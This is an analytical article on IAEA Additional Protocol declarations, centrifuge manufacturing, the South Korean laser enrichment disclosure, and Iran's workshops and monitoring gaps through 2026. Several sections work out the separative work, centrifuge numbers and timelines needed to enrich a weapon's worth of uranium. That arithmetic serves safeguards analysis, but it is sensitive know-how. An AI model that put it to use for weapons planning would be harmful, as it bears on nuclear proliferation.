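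A path is "near term" if it would take two years or less, "medium term" if it would take two to five years, and "long term" if it would take longer. The agency sets a goal for how well it should cover each path, with the highest goals for short paths that involve sensitive material or processes, such as plutonium or enrichment. It uses these goals to set targets for detecting the individual steps, and the group chooses the inspections and other work needed to meet them. The agency relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters for the undeclared steps, since there is no declared plant to inspect.

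Declared manufacturing affects the estimated time. A country that has never made a rotor tube would have to master the materials, the machining and the balancing before it could enrich uranium. A country with a working factory has already done that, so its path is shorter and it can expect more attention from the IAEA, even though it has done nothing wrong. This gives a government some incentive to understate its capacity, although an understatement would attract more attention than the truth if the agency discovered it.

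By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits each year had stayed the same or fallen for almost all of them. The IAEA had already concluded that nothing was undeclared in any of the 45. It was still adapting the method for states where that question remained open, which arguably need it most.

### What a workshop's spare capacity could produce

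Rotating Machines can make about 200 centrifuges a year but declares an output of 20. Whether the difference matters depends on how many centrifuges it would take to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, which anyone can estimate with a few assumptions.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. For a product of mass P, tails of mass W and feed of mass F, the work required is

work = P × V(product share) + W × V(tails share) − F × V(feed share)

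where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), and each share is the fraction of uranium-235. One significant quantity at 93 per cent enrichment is 26.9 kilograms of uranium. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 per cent left in the tails, the plant takes in 6,063 kilograms and discards 6,036. The work is then 26.9 × 2.2246 + 6,036 × 5.7713 − 6,063 × 4.8689, or about 5,375 units. This is usually rounded to 5,400.

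This calculation assumes a fairly modest centrifuge that performs 5 units a year. At that rate, 1,075 machines (5,375 ÷ 5) would need to run for a year. Rotating Machines would take about 5.4 years to build them at full capacity, or about six years if it kept sending 20 a year to the pilot plant and secretly made another 180.

An analyst who knew only the workshop's output of 20 machines a year would instead estimate that building 1,075 would take almost 54 years, and would see little reason to investigate further. Because a state may report output alone, it could give the agency this impression without breaking any rule.

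The estimate also depends on the quality of the machine and the uranium fed into it. The table assumes that the firm builds everything with its spare capacity of 180 a year and that the machines then run for one year. The lower two rows start from reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent instead of natural uranium, with tails of 0.711 per cent. This reduces the remaining work to about 1,300 units.

| Feed | Units per machine per year | Machines needed | Years to build them | Years in total |
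|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5 | 1,075 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Natural uranium | 10 | 538 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.5% enriched | 5 | 260 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4.5% enriched | 10 | 130 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

If the centrifuges worked twice as well, the state would need half as many, and that alone would move the natural-uranium route from long term to medium term on the IAEA's scale. If the state also used enriched feed, the same workshop would put it on a near-term path. The manufacturing entry would be identical in all four cases, because a state declares how many centrifuges a factory makes, not how well they work. If the secret centrifuges are the same model as those in the pilot plant, the IAEA may be able to estimate their performance from that plant's design and output.

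To use enriched feed, the state would have to divert about 655 kilograms of fuel-grade uranium that inspectors already count. The natural-uranium route takes longer but could use six tonnes of yellowcake from a mine. As the mine figures showed, a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed.

These totals leave out broken machines, the time needed to convert the uranium and any work on the weapon, so a real project could take longer. It could also be quicker, because the first centrifuges can start before the last ones are built. If each machine began enriching on the day it was finished, the total in the first row would fall from seven years to about three and a half. A real enrichment plant links its machines in groups, so the true figure would probably lie between the two. The IAEA's analysts would use their own standard times, but they face the same uncertainties.

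A firm might keep spare capacity because it expects a large order, or because the same tools do other work, so none of this is evidence that Ruritania has made extra centrifuges. But it gives the analyst a reason to ask what the machines and staff were doing for the rest of the year, and whether the firm bought enough high-strength material for 20 rotors or for 200.

### From an inconsistency to a visit

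Suppose that Rotating Machines has moved to an industrial estate, away from any nuclear site, and that a supplier country reports shipping it 300 centrifuge end caps. If each rotor has one cap at each end, the shipment is enough for 150 machines, but Ruritania still declares only 20.

The IAEA can first ask Ruritania to confirm the import, and Ruritania must do so within 60 days. The country officer, who handles the IAEA's dealings with a particular state, can also write under Article 2.c to ask for "amplifications or clarifications" of the manufacturing entry. This is a modest request and need not imply suspicion. But it applies only to information the state has already provided under Article 2, so it would be of little use for a factory Ruritania had never mentioned.

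If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA can write again under Article 4.d and identify a question or inconsistency it wants to resolve. It must give Ruritania a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion, and normally before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. For instance, an inspector who feared that a firm was about to empty its store could ask to go at once.

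Ruritania might have an ordinary explanation, such as that the firm bought several years' supply of caps to get a better price. In that case 260 caps should still be in stock, since twenty machines use 40. The agency could accept purchase records or photographs, or it could send inspectors after giving written notice of why they are coming and what they intend to do. At the factory they could look at the caps, examine the production and shipping records, and take samples. If they found only 100 caps, the missing 160 would be enough for 80 centrifuges.

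The IAEA must tell Ruritania about its activities within 60 days of carrying them out, and report the results within 30 days of establishing them. If the question is still unresolved, the Director General can take it to the Board of Governors.

The procedure is slow and rather polite for a good statistical reason. Honest declarations contain many mistakes, as the IAEA's own sample for Ruritania shows, so an inconsistency justifies a letter to the state but needs much more evidence behind it to justify an accusation. Suppose that one of 138 states is hiding something, that its declarations have a 90 per cent chance of producing a serious inconsistency, and that each honest state's have a 30 per cent chance. Then about 41 honest states will produce one, and a state that does so has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the guilty one. These percentages are invented, but the result would be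 similar whenever offences are rare and errors are common.

### The rule against systematic checking

Article 4.a bars the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot check every entry every year, even though doing so would avoid some of this cross-checking.

States had resisted this sort of checking well before they negotiated the Protocol. Goodman and Stern recount that in February 1992 the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states report their nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. By June, after the Board had discussed the proposal, the secretariat had dropped verification. Some of the reasons for restraint appear in the preamble to the IAEA's model text, which mentions the need to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development and to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

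There are also practical reasons for the rule. Most entries describe places with no nuclear material, so an inspector who visited them all would spend much of the year confirming that ordinary buildings, such as cafeterias, were what the declaration said they were. Many declarations give figures too coarse for a proper audit. A government could also prepare easily for a fixed programme of visits, but it cannot easily predict which detail will prompt a question.

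The criticism is that nobody may ever check an entry that looks normal. This matters less for mines and nuclear sites, where the IAEA can make selective visits that the state does not expect. If a false entry for a factory elsewhere fits the other evidence, the IAEA has no question or inconsistency to justify a visit.

Even limited random checks would help. If a country declared 40 factories and four of the entries were false, inspectors who visited ten at random would have a 70 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the four. They would also learn how often ordinary entries are wrong, which would help them judge the next inconsistency. Under the present rule, the agency mostly visits factories it already has doubts about, so it learns little about the rest.

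How much the rule restricts the IAEA in practice depends on what counts as a question, and the Protocol sets no minimum. Unexplained spare capacity of 180 centrifuges would surely qualify, and a missing date might. But if the IAEA treated every trivial gap as grounds for a visit, it would soon be checking systematically in effect, and states would object. The rule seems sensible for buildings and mines but too strict for the few factories that make centrifuges or reprocessing equipment.

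### What comparison cannot find

An undeclared workshop has no entry to compare, so the IAEA would have to learn of it from something the workshop needed or produced, such as imported parts or a centrifuge found elsewhere. If the workshop bought ordinary materials within the country, made every part itself and sent the machines to another undeclared plant, the declarations might remain consistent.

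A government can also declare the workshop but lie about its capacity. If Ruritania gave the capacity as 25 machines instead of 200, its declared output of 20 would seem close to the maximum. Its building entry and trade reports would still be correct. To discover the lie, the IAEA would need to see the machinery or find records of purchases that a workshop of the declared size could not use.

Lying becomes harder as more of the evidence comes from sources the government does not control. A government can make its own declarations agree with one another, but it cannot change a foreign supplier's export report or remove every trace of uranium from an old laboratory. A country that makes most of its own equipment can maintain a false account more easily than one that imports it, because fewer outsiders know what equipment it has.

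### South Korea in 2004

The best-known disclosure connected with a Protocol declaration came from South Korea while it was preparing one, not from an analyst who had spotted an inconsistency. South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since 1975. Its protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), so its first declaration was due by 17 August.

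On 23 August, during discussions about that declaration, South Korea told the agency that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. According to the IAEA (2004), South Korea said that these were laboratory experiments that had produced only milligrams, and that the government had not known about them. Inspectors visited the country three times over the following months, according to the Arms Control Association.

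Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* puts the amount at 0.2 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported enrichment "from 10% to 77%", which probably means the average was about 10 per cent and the best sample reached 77. At the average enrichment, the uranium contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The scientists, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), had originally used the equipment to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

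The inquiry then uncovered a larger omission. Director General ElBaradei told the Board that South Korea had produced about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal at three undeclared facilities in the 1980s, and that the scientists had used a little of it in the laser experiments. Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research* quotes him as calling the failure to report the work "a matter of serious concern". (AVLIS stands for atomic vapour laser isotope separation.) The IAEA (2004) announced that the Board had endorsed his view and ended its discussion in November 2004. The Board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

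South Korea should have reported the enriched uranium and the metal under its old agreement, even without a protocol. Staying silent seems to have become riskier in 2004, because officials had to ask research institutes about past and present work, and inspectors would soon be able to take samples in any building on a nuclear site. According to Nautilus, KAERI told its ministry about the experiments only in late June, less than two months before the declaration was due. KAERI had apparently thought it could conceal them because the amount of material was so small.

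The Protocol may not be the only reason for South Korea's admission. The Los Angeles Times reported that the country had turned inspectors away several times in the preceding years, so the IAEA was evidently already interested in the subject. South Korean laser research was not secret either. Gorwitz, in *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, dates it to the early 1980s. But given the timing, the declaration probably at least hastened the admission. The case also suggests that a duty to declare can be effective when scientists have hidden work from their own government, which is a different problem from a government that intends to cheat.

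Few other cases are public because the IAEA keeps declarations and most of its correspondence with states confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often a letter under Article 2.c uncovers a real problem or how many hidden activities have gone unnoticed.

### The conclusions the IAEA draws each year

The agency publishes its overall findings. It draws the broader conclusion about a state only if it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. For 2025, the latest year available, it drew that conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

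The IAEA had also drawn this conclusion for 75 states in 2024, including Morocco for the first time. That year, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. At the end of 2004, only 61 states had a comprehensive agreement and were applying a protocol, up from 40 a year earlier, according to the IAEA statement reproduced by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

The IAEA did not necessarily suspect all of the other 63 states that received the narrower conclusion in 2025. Ukraine, for example, has missed the broader conclusion more than once because wartime conditions outside its control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its material. The European Union noted in June 2026 that the agency had found nothing in Ukraine to raise a proliferation concern.

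Eleven states received no conclusion, according to figures reported by Sada El-Balad. They still had an old form of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old form suspends both a state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out verification there, so the IAEA has too little to compare.

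## Iran's centrifuge workshops and the limits of the manufacturing list

Iran is a useful test of the manufacturing declaration because the IAEA has dealt with its centrifuge industry under very different rules. From December 2003 to February 2006, Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, as the model text allows. It applied the protocol again from January 2016, along with the much stricter terms of the 2015 nuclear deal. Since February 2021 it has applied neither.

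### The workshops Iran declared

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the agency sent two staff to Iran in mid-May 2004 to explain its guidelines for declarations. Iran submitted its first declarations on 21 May, four weeks before the deadline.

The declarations are confidential, but the IAEA's reports to its Board describe some of what Iran disclosed. Iran named nine sites that had made centrifuge parts. Some were private workshops, and others were on land owned by the Defence Industries Organization (DIO), a state arms manufacturer. Annex I alone would probably have produced a shorter list. Iran had separately promised in February 2004 to stop assembling centrifuges and, as far as possible, to stop making their parts. To check this promise, the IAEA needed to see every workshop that made parts, including any that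 made only bearings or casings, which Annex I does not list.

Inspectors had difficulty getting access to the military workshops. They took samples at some of them in January 2004. An internal IAEA document described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says* shows that they could not use their own cameras or electronic equipment. In April they did not check the DIO workshops because Iran and the IAEA could not agree on terms. They returned at the end of May.

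Iran changed its account of the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than its earlier P-1, several times. In October 2003 it gave the IAEA what it called the full scope of its nuclear activities, but omitted the P-2. It then said that a private company in Tehran had made all the parts, including the composite rotors, and that none had been imported. By June 2004 it had acknowledged importing some magnets and making the rotors in a different workshop, on a DIO site. Rotor tubes are the first item in Annex I, but an entry based on Iran's earlier account would have given inspectors the wrong location.

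The magnet enquiries also raised doubts about the scale of the work. Iran described its P-2 programme as small, yet the company had asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 suitable magnets and mentioned larger orders to follow. Its owner said he had quoted the higher numbers to attract the supplier. That may be true, but the IAEA asked Iran to explain how the enquiries fitted such a small programme. Annex I does not cover the manufacture of centrifuge magnets, so a declaration limited to the list would not have raised the question.

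The IAEA (2006) was still investigating particles of low and highly enriched uranium in environmental samples from places where Iran had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. Iran maintained that the particles had arrived on second-hand imported components. A workshop that only shapes new metal should contain no enriched uranium, so a few swabs can show that its history is more complicated than its declaration suggests.

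When Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, the IAEA lost both the declarations and complementary access. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plant at Natanz under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement and count the centrifuges there, but they had no regular way to find out how many others the workshops had made. An interim agreement in November 2013 restored some access, but a proper system of monitoring began only when the nuclear deal took effect on 16 January 2016.

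### What the 2015 deal added

Iran concluded the deal with six governments and the European Union in July 2015. The deal's nuclear terms are in its *Annex I*, which was published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, and is unrelated to the Protocol's Annex I. Iran agreed to apply the Protocol again, so the new terms added to the Protocol's ordinary declarations.

| | Additional Protocol | 2015 deal |
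|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes | Scale of operations at each location that makes them | A starting inventory of every tube, reports of all changes, and counting and numbering by the IAEA |
| Bellows | No manufacturing declaration | The same as for rotor tubes |
| Complete centrifuges | Scale of assembly at each location | Limits on production, and monitoring of stored machines |
| Production equipment | Not declared | Declaration and continuous monitoring of the machines and mandrels used to make tubes and bellows |
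| Uranium concentrate | Mine and plant capacity, annual national production, and stocks above 10 tonnes | Enough information to verify all production and stocks, and monitoring of transfers to a conversion plant |
| Intended duration | As long as the state applies the Protocol | 20 years for tubes and bellows, 25 for concentrate |

The deal's negotiators, like the Protocol's drafters, evidently considered the rotor the crucial part of a centrifuge, which cannot enrich uranium without one. From the end of the deal's eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but it had to make them without rotors until the end of the tenth year.

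They also added bellows, the flexible joints between the tubes of a long rotor. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes the rotor of Iran's most common centrifuge as about 180 centimetres long, with aluminium tubes 40 centimetres long and bellows of maraging steel. Those lengths fit the usual description of the IR-1 as four tubes joined by three bellows. If a country declares 4,000 such tubes, enough for 1,000 machines, it should need 3,000 bellows. If inspectors find that it has made 6,000, the extra bellows may be spares, or they may be for another 4,000 tubes being made elsewhere. Inspectors could not detect this mismatch from an annual statement about tubes alone. The check does not work for designs that need no bellows, such as a centrifuge with a single short tube.

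An inventory shows where the parts are now, which an output figure cannot. A state that declares 2,000 tubes this year may have installed them, broken them or sent them to a secret plant. Under the deal, Iran had to account for each tube, and the IAEA could put numbers on them. Finding a tube without a number would be evidence of undeclared production, and Iran would have to explain any numbered tube that was missing. Iran also could not write off missing centrifuges as breakages, because the IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it.

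The deal's equipment rule required Iran to declare its flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels, the cores on which these machines shape tubes. Iran had to declare this equipment even when it was idle, whereas a state may leave idle equipment out of its Protocol declaration. A flow-forming machine presses a short, thick metal cylinder against a mandrel until the metal becomes a long, thin tube. A filament-winding machine wraps resin-coated fibre around a mandrel to make a composite tube. The IAEA could seal the equipment or monitor it by camera.

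Continuous monitoring also makes it harder to lie about output. Footage of a flow-forming machine running every night for months would be difficult to reconcile with a declared output of 20 tubes.

The rules on uranium concentrate filled a gap in monitoring between the mill and the conversion plant. Iran had to let the IAEA confirm that all its concentrate, whether produced at home (at Gchine, for example) or bought abroad, went to a conversion plant. If the IAEA had only an annual national total, the roughly six tonnes needed for one weapon could go missing on the way.

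These provisions applied to the places and machines that Iran declared, so cameras would not have monitored an undeclared filament-winding machine. Such machines also make ordinary pipes and pressure vessels, and a government could plausibly buy one through an industrial firm. But a secret workshop would have needed its own equipment, materials and skilled staff, because it could not easily have borrowed them from a factory under surveillance.

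### From reduced monitoring to no cameras

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later, Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, along with the Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

At first Iran let the IAEA keep some of the cameras running but held on to the recordings, so the agency could hope to fill the gap later if the parties revived the deal. In June 2021 an attack, which Iran called sabotage, damaged a centrifuge component workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and Iran moved the work to other cities. The Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, reported that on 19 January 2022 Iran told the IAEA it would make rotor tubes and bellows at Isfahan. Other component machines went to Natanz. According to AFP's *Iran starts production at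 centrifuge component workshop* (2022), the IAEA finished installing cameras there on 12 April, and Iran planned to start the machines the next day. Under the Protocol's annual timetable alone, Iran would not have had to declare the new rotor workshop until May 2023.

In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The cameras at the new Natanz workshop had been there for about two months. The IAEA concluded that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate.

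### Why the IAEA cannot recover the missing years

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of something that inspectors have counted or measured. If they count the rotors in a store and seal the door, they can rely on that count while the seal remains intact. If somebody breaks the seal, the inspectors can often restore continuity by counting again, because they still know how many rotors there should be.

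A workshop that has kept working is harder to deal with, since the correct total has changed. For centrifuges, the balance is

expected stock = last verified stock + machines made − machines scrapped or destroyed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last verified stock was 10,000 centrifuges, and that Iran later says it made 12,000 more and scrapped 2,000. Inspectors visit every declared building and find 20,000, which matches Iran's figures. But if Iran had really made 13,000 and kept the extra 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors would still find 20,000 in those buildings, so their count cannot establish that Iran declared every centrifuge it made.

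The IAEA could still narrow the range by comparing purchases of carbon fibre and maraging steel with the declared output, examining the machines for wear, reading production logs and interviewing staff. Foreign suppliers might provide records that Iran cannot alter. An estimate accurate to within 10 per cent would be impressive after several years, but it would still leave an uncertainty of 1,200 centrifuges in the example.

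A much smaller number now matters. A state that starts with natural uranium needs roughly a thousand modest centrifuges running for a year to enrich enough for one weapon. Iran, however, had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent in June 2025. Starting from 60 per cent and leaving 20 per cent in the tails, the remaining enrichment for one significant quantity takes about 75 separative work units. About 180 centrifuges, each performing 5 units a year, could do it in a month. (In practice Iran would also have to set up the plant and connect the machines.)

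Inspectors can begin a new record at any time. They did something similar in 2004, when they visited Iranian workshops to establish a baseline for monitoring the suspension of component production (IAEA, 2004). A new record would show what the declared workshops made after it began, but it could not rule out machines that Iran had already made and hidden.

### The strikes and the missing count

Before the war, the IAEA still knew a good deal about Iran's three declared enrichment plants. Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz the next day. The three plants then held more than 20,000 installed centrifuges in 125 cascades, or linked groups. That is only the minimum number Iran had, because inspectors had not been able to verify centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021.

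There were hints of others. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it intended to replace the centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow with a more advanced type, the IR-6. At an average of about 160 machines per cascade, that would take nearly 1,000 of them. Iran presumably had these machines in storage or expected to make them soon. That day it also told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which would need centrifuges too. The IAEA planned to examine the new plant on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day and the visit never took place.

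The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, and they ended two days later. The IAEA found from satellite images that the strikes had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran had made and tested advanced rotors. The images show damage to buildings, but the IAEA needs to know what happened to the equipment inside. Iran had moved machines out of Karaj three years earlier, so it may have lost less there than the images suggest. It could also have moved equipment out of the other workshops without the IAEA's knowledge.

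The bombing also made the centrifuge balance harder to reconstruct. Iran could now say that several thousand machines lie under the rubble at Natanz, and inspectors might never be able to count them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that some centrifuges probably survived.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for the inspectors' return, but Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. That June, the agency told its Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, or determine whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing them. It attributed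 this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes.

The situation had not improved by November 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. They had still never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA did not know the plant's precise location in June, and in a confidential report of 13 November it said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

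### Iran's legal position and the replies

Iran relies on different arguments for its workshops and its nuclear facilities. It signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it treats the Protocol as a voluntary measure it could stop applying. Routine inspections under the comprehensive agreement don't cover a rotor workshop that has no nuclear material.

The IAEA replies that Iran's refusal to apply the Protocol is contrary to Security Council resolutions dating back to 2006. These resolutions also require Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, which the IAEA interprets to include making centrifuges. Iran and the IAEA's Board disagree about whether the resolutions are still in force. The UN Security Council (2015) ended them as part of the nuclear deal, through a new resolution due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. Shortly before then, Britain, France and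 Germany used a clause that lets a party to the deal restore the old resolutions. The Board considers them to have applied again since 28 September 2025. Iran says they are terminated and points out that two permanent members of the Council reject their return.

Iran makes a more ambitious argument about its declared nuclear facilities. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (September 2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, invoked Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concern obligations that have become impossible to perform and circumstances that have changed fundamentally. Najafi argued that nobody can provide safe access to plants under threat of attack, and that the IAEA itself had stopped its inspections for safety reasons. He insisted that Iran was unable to perform its obligations but had not stopped or suspended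 them.

The danger is real, and the IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. A visit to a collapsed enrichment hall can reasonably be called impossible. That argument is much less convincing for the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the June 2025 strikes, or for written reports on nuclear material, which Iran could send without admitting anyone. The visits to Bushehr in June and September 2026 show that Iran can arrange inspections when it wants to. Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended anything is also hard to reconcile with Iran's law of July 2025.

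The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The EEAS replied for the European Union that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning to all the facilities. Britain argued in *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had given Iran more than a year to cooperate, but Iran's cooperation had not improved. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance.

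Najafi also blamed the war for the IAEA's loss of continuity of knowledge. This is largely right for enriched uranium, which inspectors were verifying until the strikes began, but wrong for centrifuges, rotors, bellows and uranium ore concentrate, because Iran had removed the monitoring equipment three years earlier.

Neither side had moved much by the Board's November meeting. The IAEA proposed a gradual return, but Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Even if Iran let inspectors back into every nuclear facility, it could keep its rotor workshops closed to them until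 it agreed to apply the Protocol or accepted a new deal.

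## Keeping the list of activities up to date

The 2015 deal obliged Iran to declare its bellows and flow-forming machines. The Protocol doesn't require any state to declare these, because Annex I still lists the same fifteen activities that the Board approved in May 1997. The negotiators expected the list to need frequent revision and gave the Board a simple way to amend it, which the Board doesn't seem to have used.

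### How an amendment would work

Under Article 16.b of the model text, the Board can amend either annex after receiving advice from an open-ended working group of experts that it sets up. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. No parliament has to ratify it, and Mayhew explains in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the annexes to all protocols change automatically.

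Goodman and Stern add details from the negotiating record. "Open-ended" means that any IAEA member state can send an expert, whether or not it sits on the Board. The group follows the Board's usual practice, so it would normally seek consensus. Its report has no legal force, and the Board can reject or rewrite it. When the Board approved the model text, it agreed to set up a working group whenever anyone proposed an amendment.

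If the Board added the manufacture of centrifuge bellows on 10 June 2027, the change would take effect on 10 October, and states would name their bellows makers in the update due on 15 May 2028. Each government would have to get this information from its firms. The US Commerce Department, for example, would need to add a sixteenth activity code to its form and might have to change its regulations first, which could easily take more than four months.

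According to Goodman and Stern, nobody had formally proposed an amendment as of 2023. No amendment seems to have been published by late 2026, but many Board documents are confidential, so states could be discussing a proposal privately.

### Why the negotiators wanted a simple procedure

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the debate over amending the lists from the records of Committee 24. The secretariat's draft let the Board amend the lists by a two-thirds majority, with immediate effect. Spain objected that it did not always have a seat on the Board, and that parliaments might dislike being bound by a body on which their country was not always represented. It wanted amendments to also require approval by the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members. Egypt and Syria wanted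 each state to approve any change to its own protocol. Finland suggested that a change should apply after 90 days unless a state entered a reservation.

Germany argued that requiring each state to approve changes to the list individually would be cumbersome and would leave states with different lists. If only half the states had accepted an entry for bellows, for example, the IAEA's analysts would have had to check which list applied to a country before they could infer anything from the absence of bellows in its declaration. The secretariat added that technical agreements increasingly allowed such changes without the consent of every party.

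Belgium proposed the working group in October 1996 as a compromise. States without a Board seat could take part in the technical discussion, but none could opt out of the result. Germany later secured a four-month delay before an amendment takes effect, up from three months.

The compromise lets amendments apply quickly, but agreeing on them may still be difficult. If the working group insists on consensus, a single state can block a recommendation. The group could still send the Board a set of options to vote on, but the Board generally prefers to avoid divisive votes on technical matters.

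### Four materials out, three reprocessing items in

Committee 24 first met from 2 to 4 July 1996, with 61 states present, according to the IAEA. It worked from a secretariat draft that listed sixteen activities. The committee kept twelve in some form, dropped the manufacture of tritium, enriched lithium, beryllium and boron-10, and added chopping machines, criticality-safe tanks and hot cells.

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapon designers use in hydrogen bombs and to increase the yield of fission bombs. Reactors produce it when lithium-6, the lighter isotope of lithium, absorbs neutrons. Japan wanted to delete the entries for both tritium and enriched lithium. It argued that nobody can build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, so safeguards that prevented the atomic bomb would make the two entries unnecessary. The chair left enriched lithium out of his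 next draft but kept an entry for facilities that recover tritium.

Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria defended the tritium entry. Rosenthal and colleagues record the argument that "a reasonably competent first-time weapon developing state" could build boosted weapons. This is a good answer to Japan, whose argument ignored boosting. But a state can build a simple fission bomb without tritium, so the entry would have been more useful for judging how advanced a weapons programme was than for finding its source of uranium or plutonium.

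Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland wanted to keep beryllium on the list, partly because manufacturing it indicates something about a country's industrial capabilities. Opponents replied that other materials, including water, can also reflect neutrons back into a reactor's core.

Accounts differ on what the secretariat wanted. Rosenthal and colleagues write that it made a strong case for including tritium, beryllium and boron-10. But in the remarks Mayhew quotes from the same meeting, Richard Hooper argues only for tritium, whose existence shows that there is nuclear material somewhere.

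Of the reprocessing items, Austria suggested chopping machines after the July meetings, and the United States suggested hot cells in October. In January 1997 Canada presented a replacement list, prepared in informal consultations, that included both, along with criticality-safe tanks, but left out tritium, beryllium and boron-10. The chair adopted most of the list, saying the three materials did not have enough support. He urged states to report them voluntarily and noted that the annexes would need review more often than the rest of the text.

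The committee also dropped the maintenance of listed equipment. The secretariat had argued that a state might import sensitive machines rather than make them, but would still have to maintain them. It also pointed out that workers recover a significant amount of enriched uranium when they service electromagnetic separators. The committee decided that places that only did maintenance, and that the state did not already report for another reason, would be rare or non-existent.

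Some of the remaining wording is vague because that helped states agree. Under earlier drafts, states would have reported both production and production capacity. Brazil wanted to remove both figures, while the United States wanted the IAEA to be able to spot a large gap between them. Germany thought orders of magnitude would be enough. The chair proposed "scale of operations" instead, and the committee accepted it without discussing what it meant. As a result, a state may report a factory's output without its capacity.

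Heavy water and graphite caused a similar dispute. Canada's list covered them only if they were for reactor use. Australia objected that a state with a heavy-water plant but no heavy-water reactor could claim it had nothing to declare. The committee removed the reactor-use wording from Annex I, but it remained in the Annex II definitions that Canada's list referred to. Australia therefore put on record its understanding that the IAEA would ask about production for every purpose. Germany replied that being less explicit about details sometimes helps to reach consensus.

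### Accelerators, tritium and breeding blankets

In his 2022 study of the annexes, Mayhew considered 38 technologies and materials and argued in detail for adding three activities to Annex I.

One is the use of accelerator-driven systems, in which an accelerator fires particles, usually protons, at a heavy-metal target to knock neutrons out of it. The neutrons drive fission in a core that could not sustain a chain reaction by itself, and can also turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Mayhew cites a 1998 American analysis that put the possible output at two kilograms of plutonium a year, and a 2013 Swedish report that put it at three to four. At those rates, a state would need two to four years to make one significant quantity. The Swedish report adds that such a system is well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium and can avoid the frequent refuelling that might reveal a conventional reactor's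 purpose.

Accelerator-driven systems are expensive, and a state that wants plutonium has simpler options, which is an argument against adding them to the list. A state that fuels one with uranium must already declare the uranium. The gap therefore mainly concerns accelerators away from any nuclear site and with no declared nuclear material, which a state could use to irradiate uranium in secret. An entry for these would need a minimum beam power so that hospitals and physics laboratories do not have to declare machines that could never make a useful amount of plutonium.

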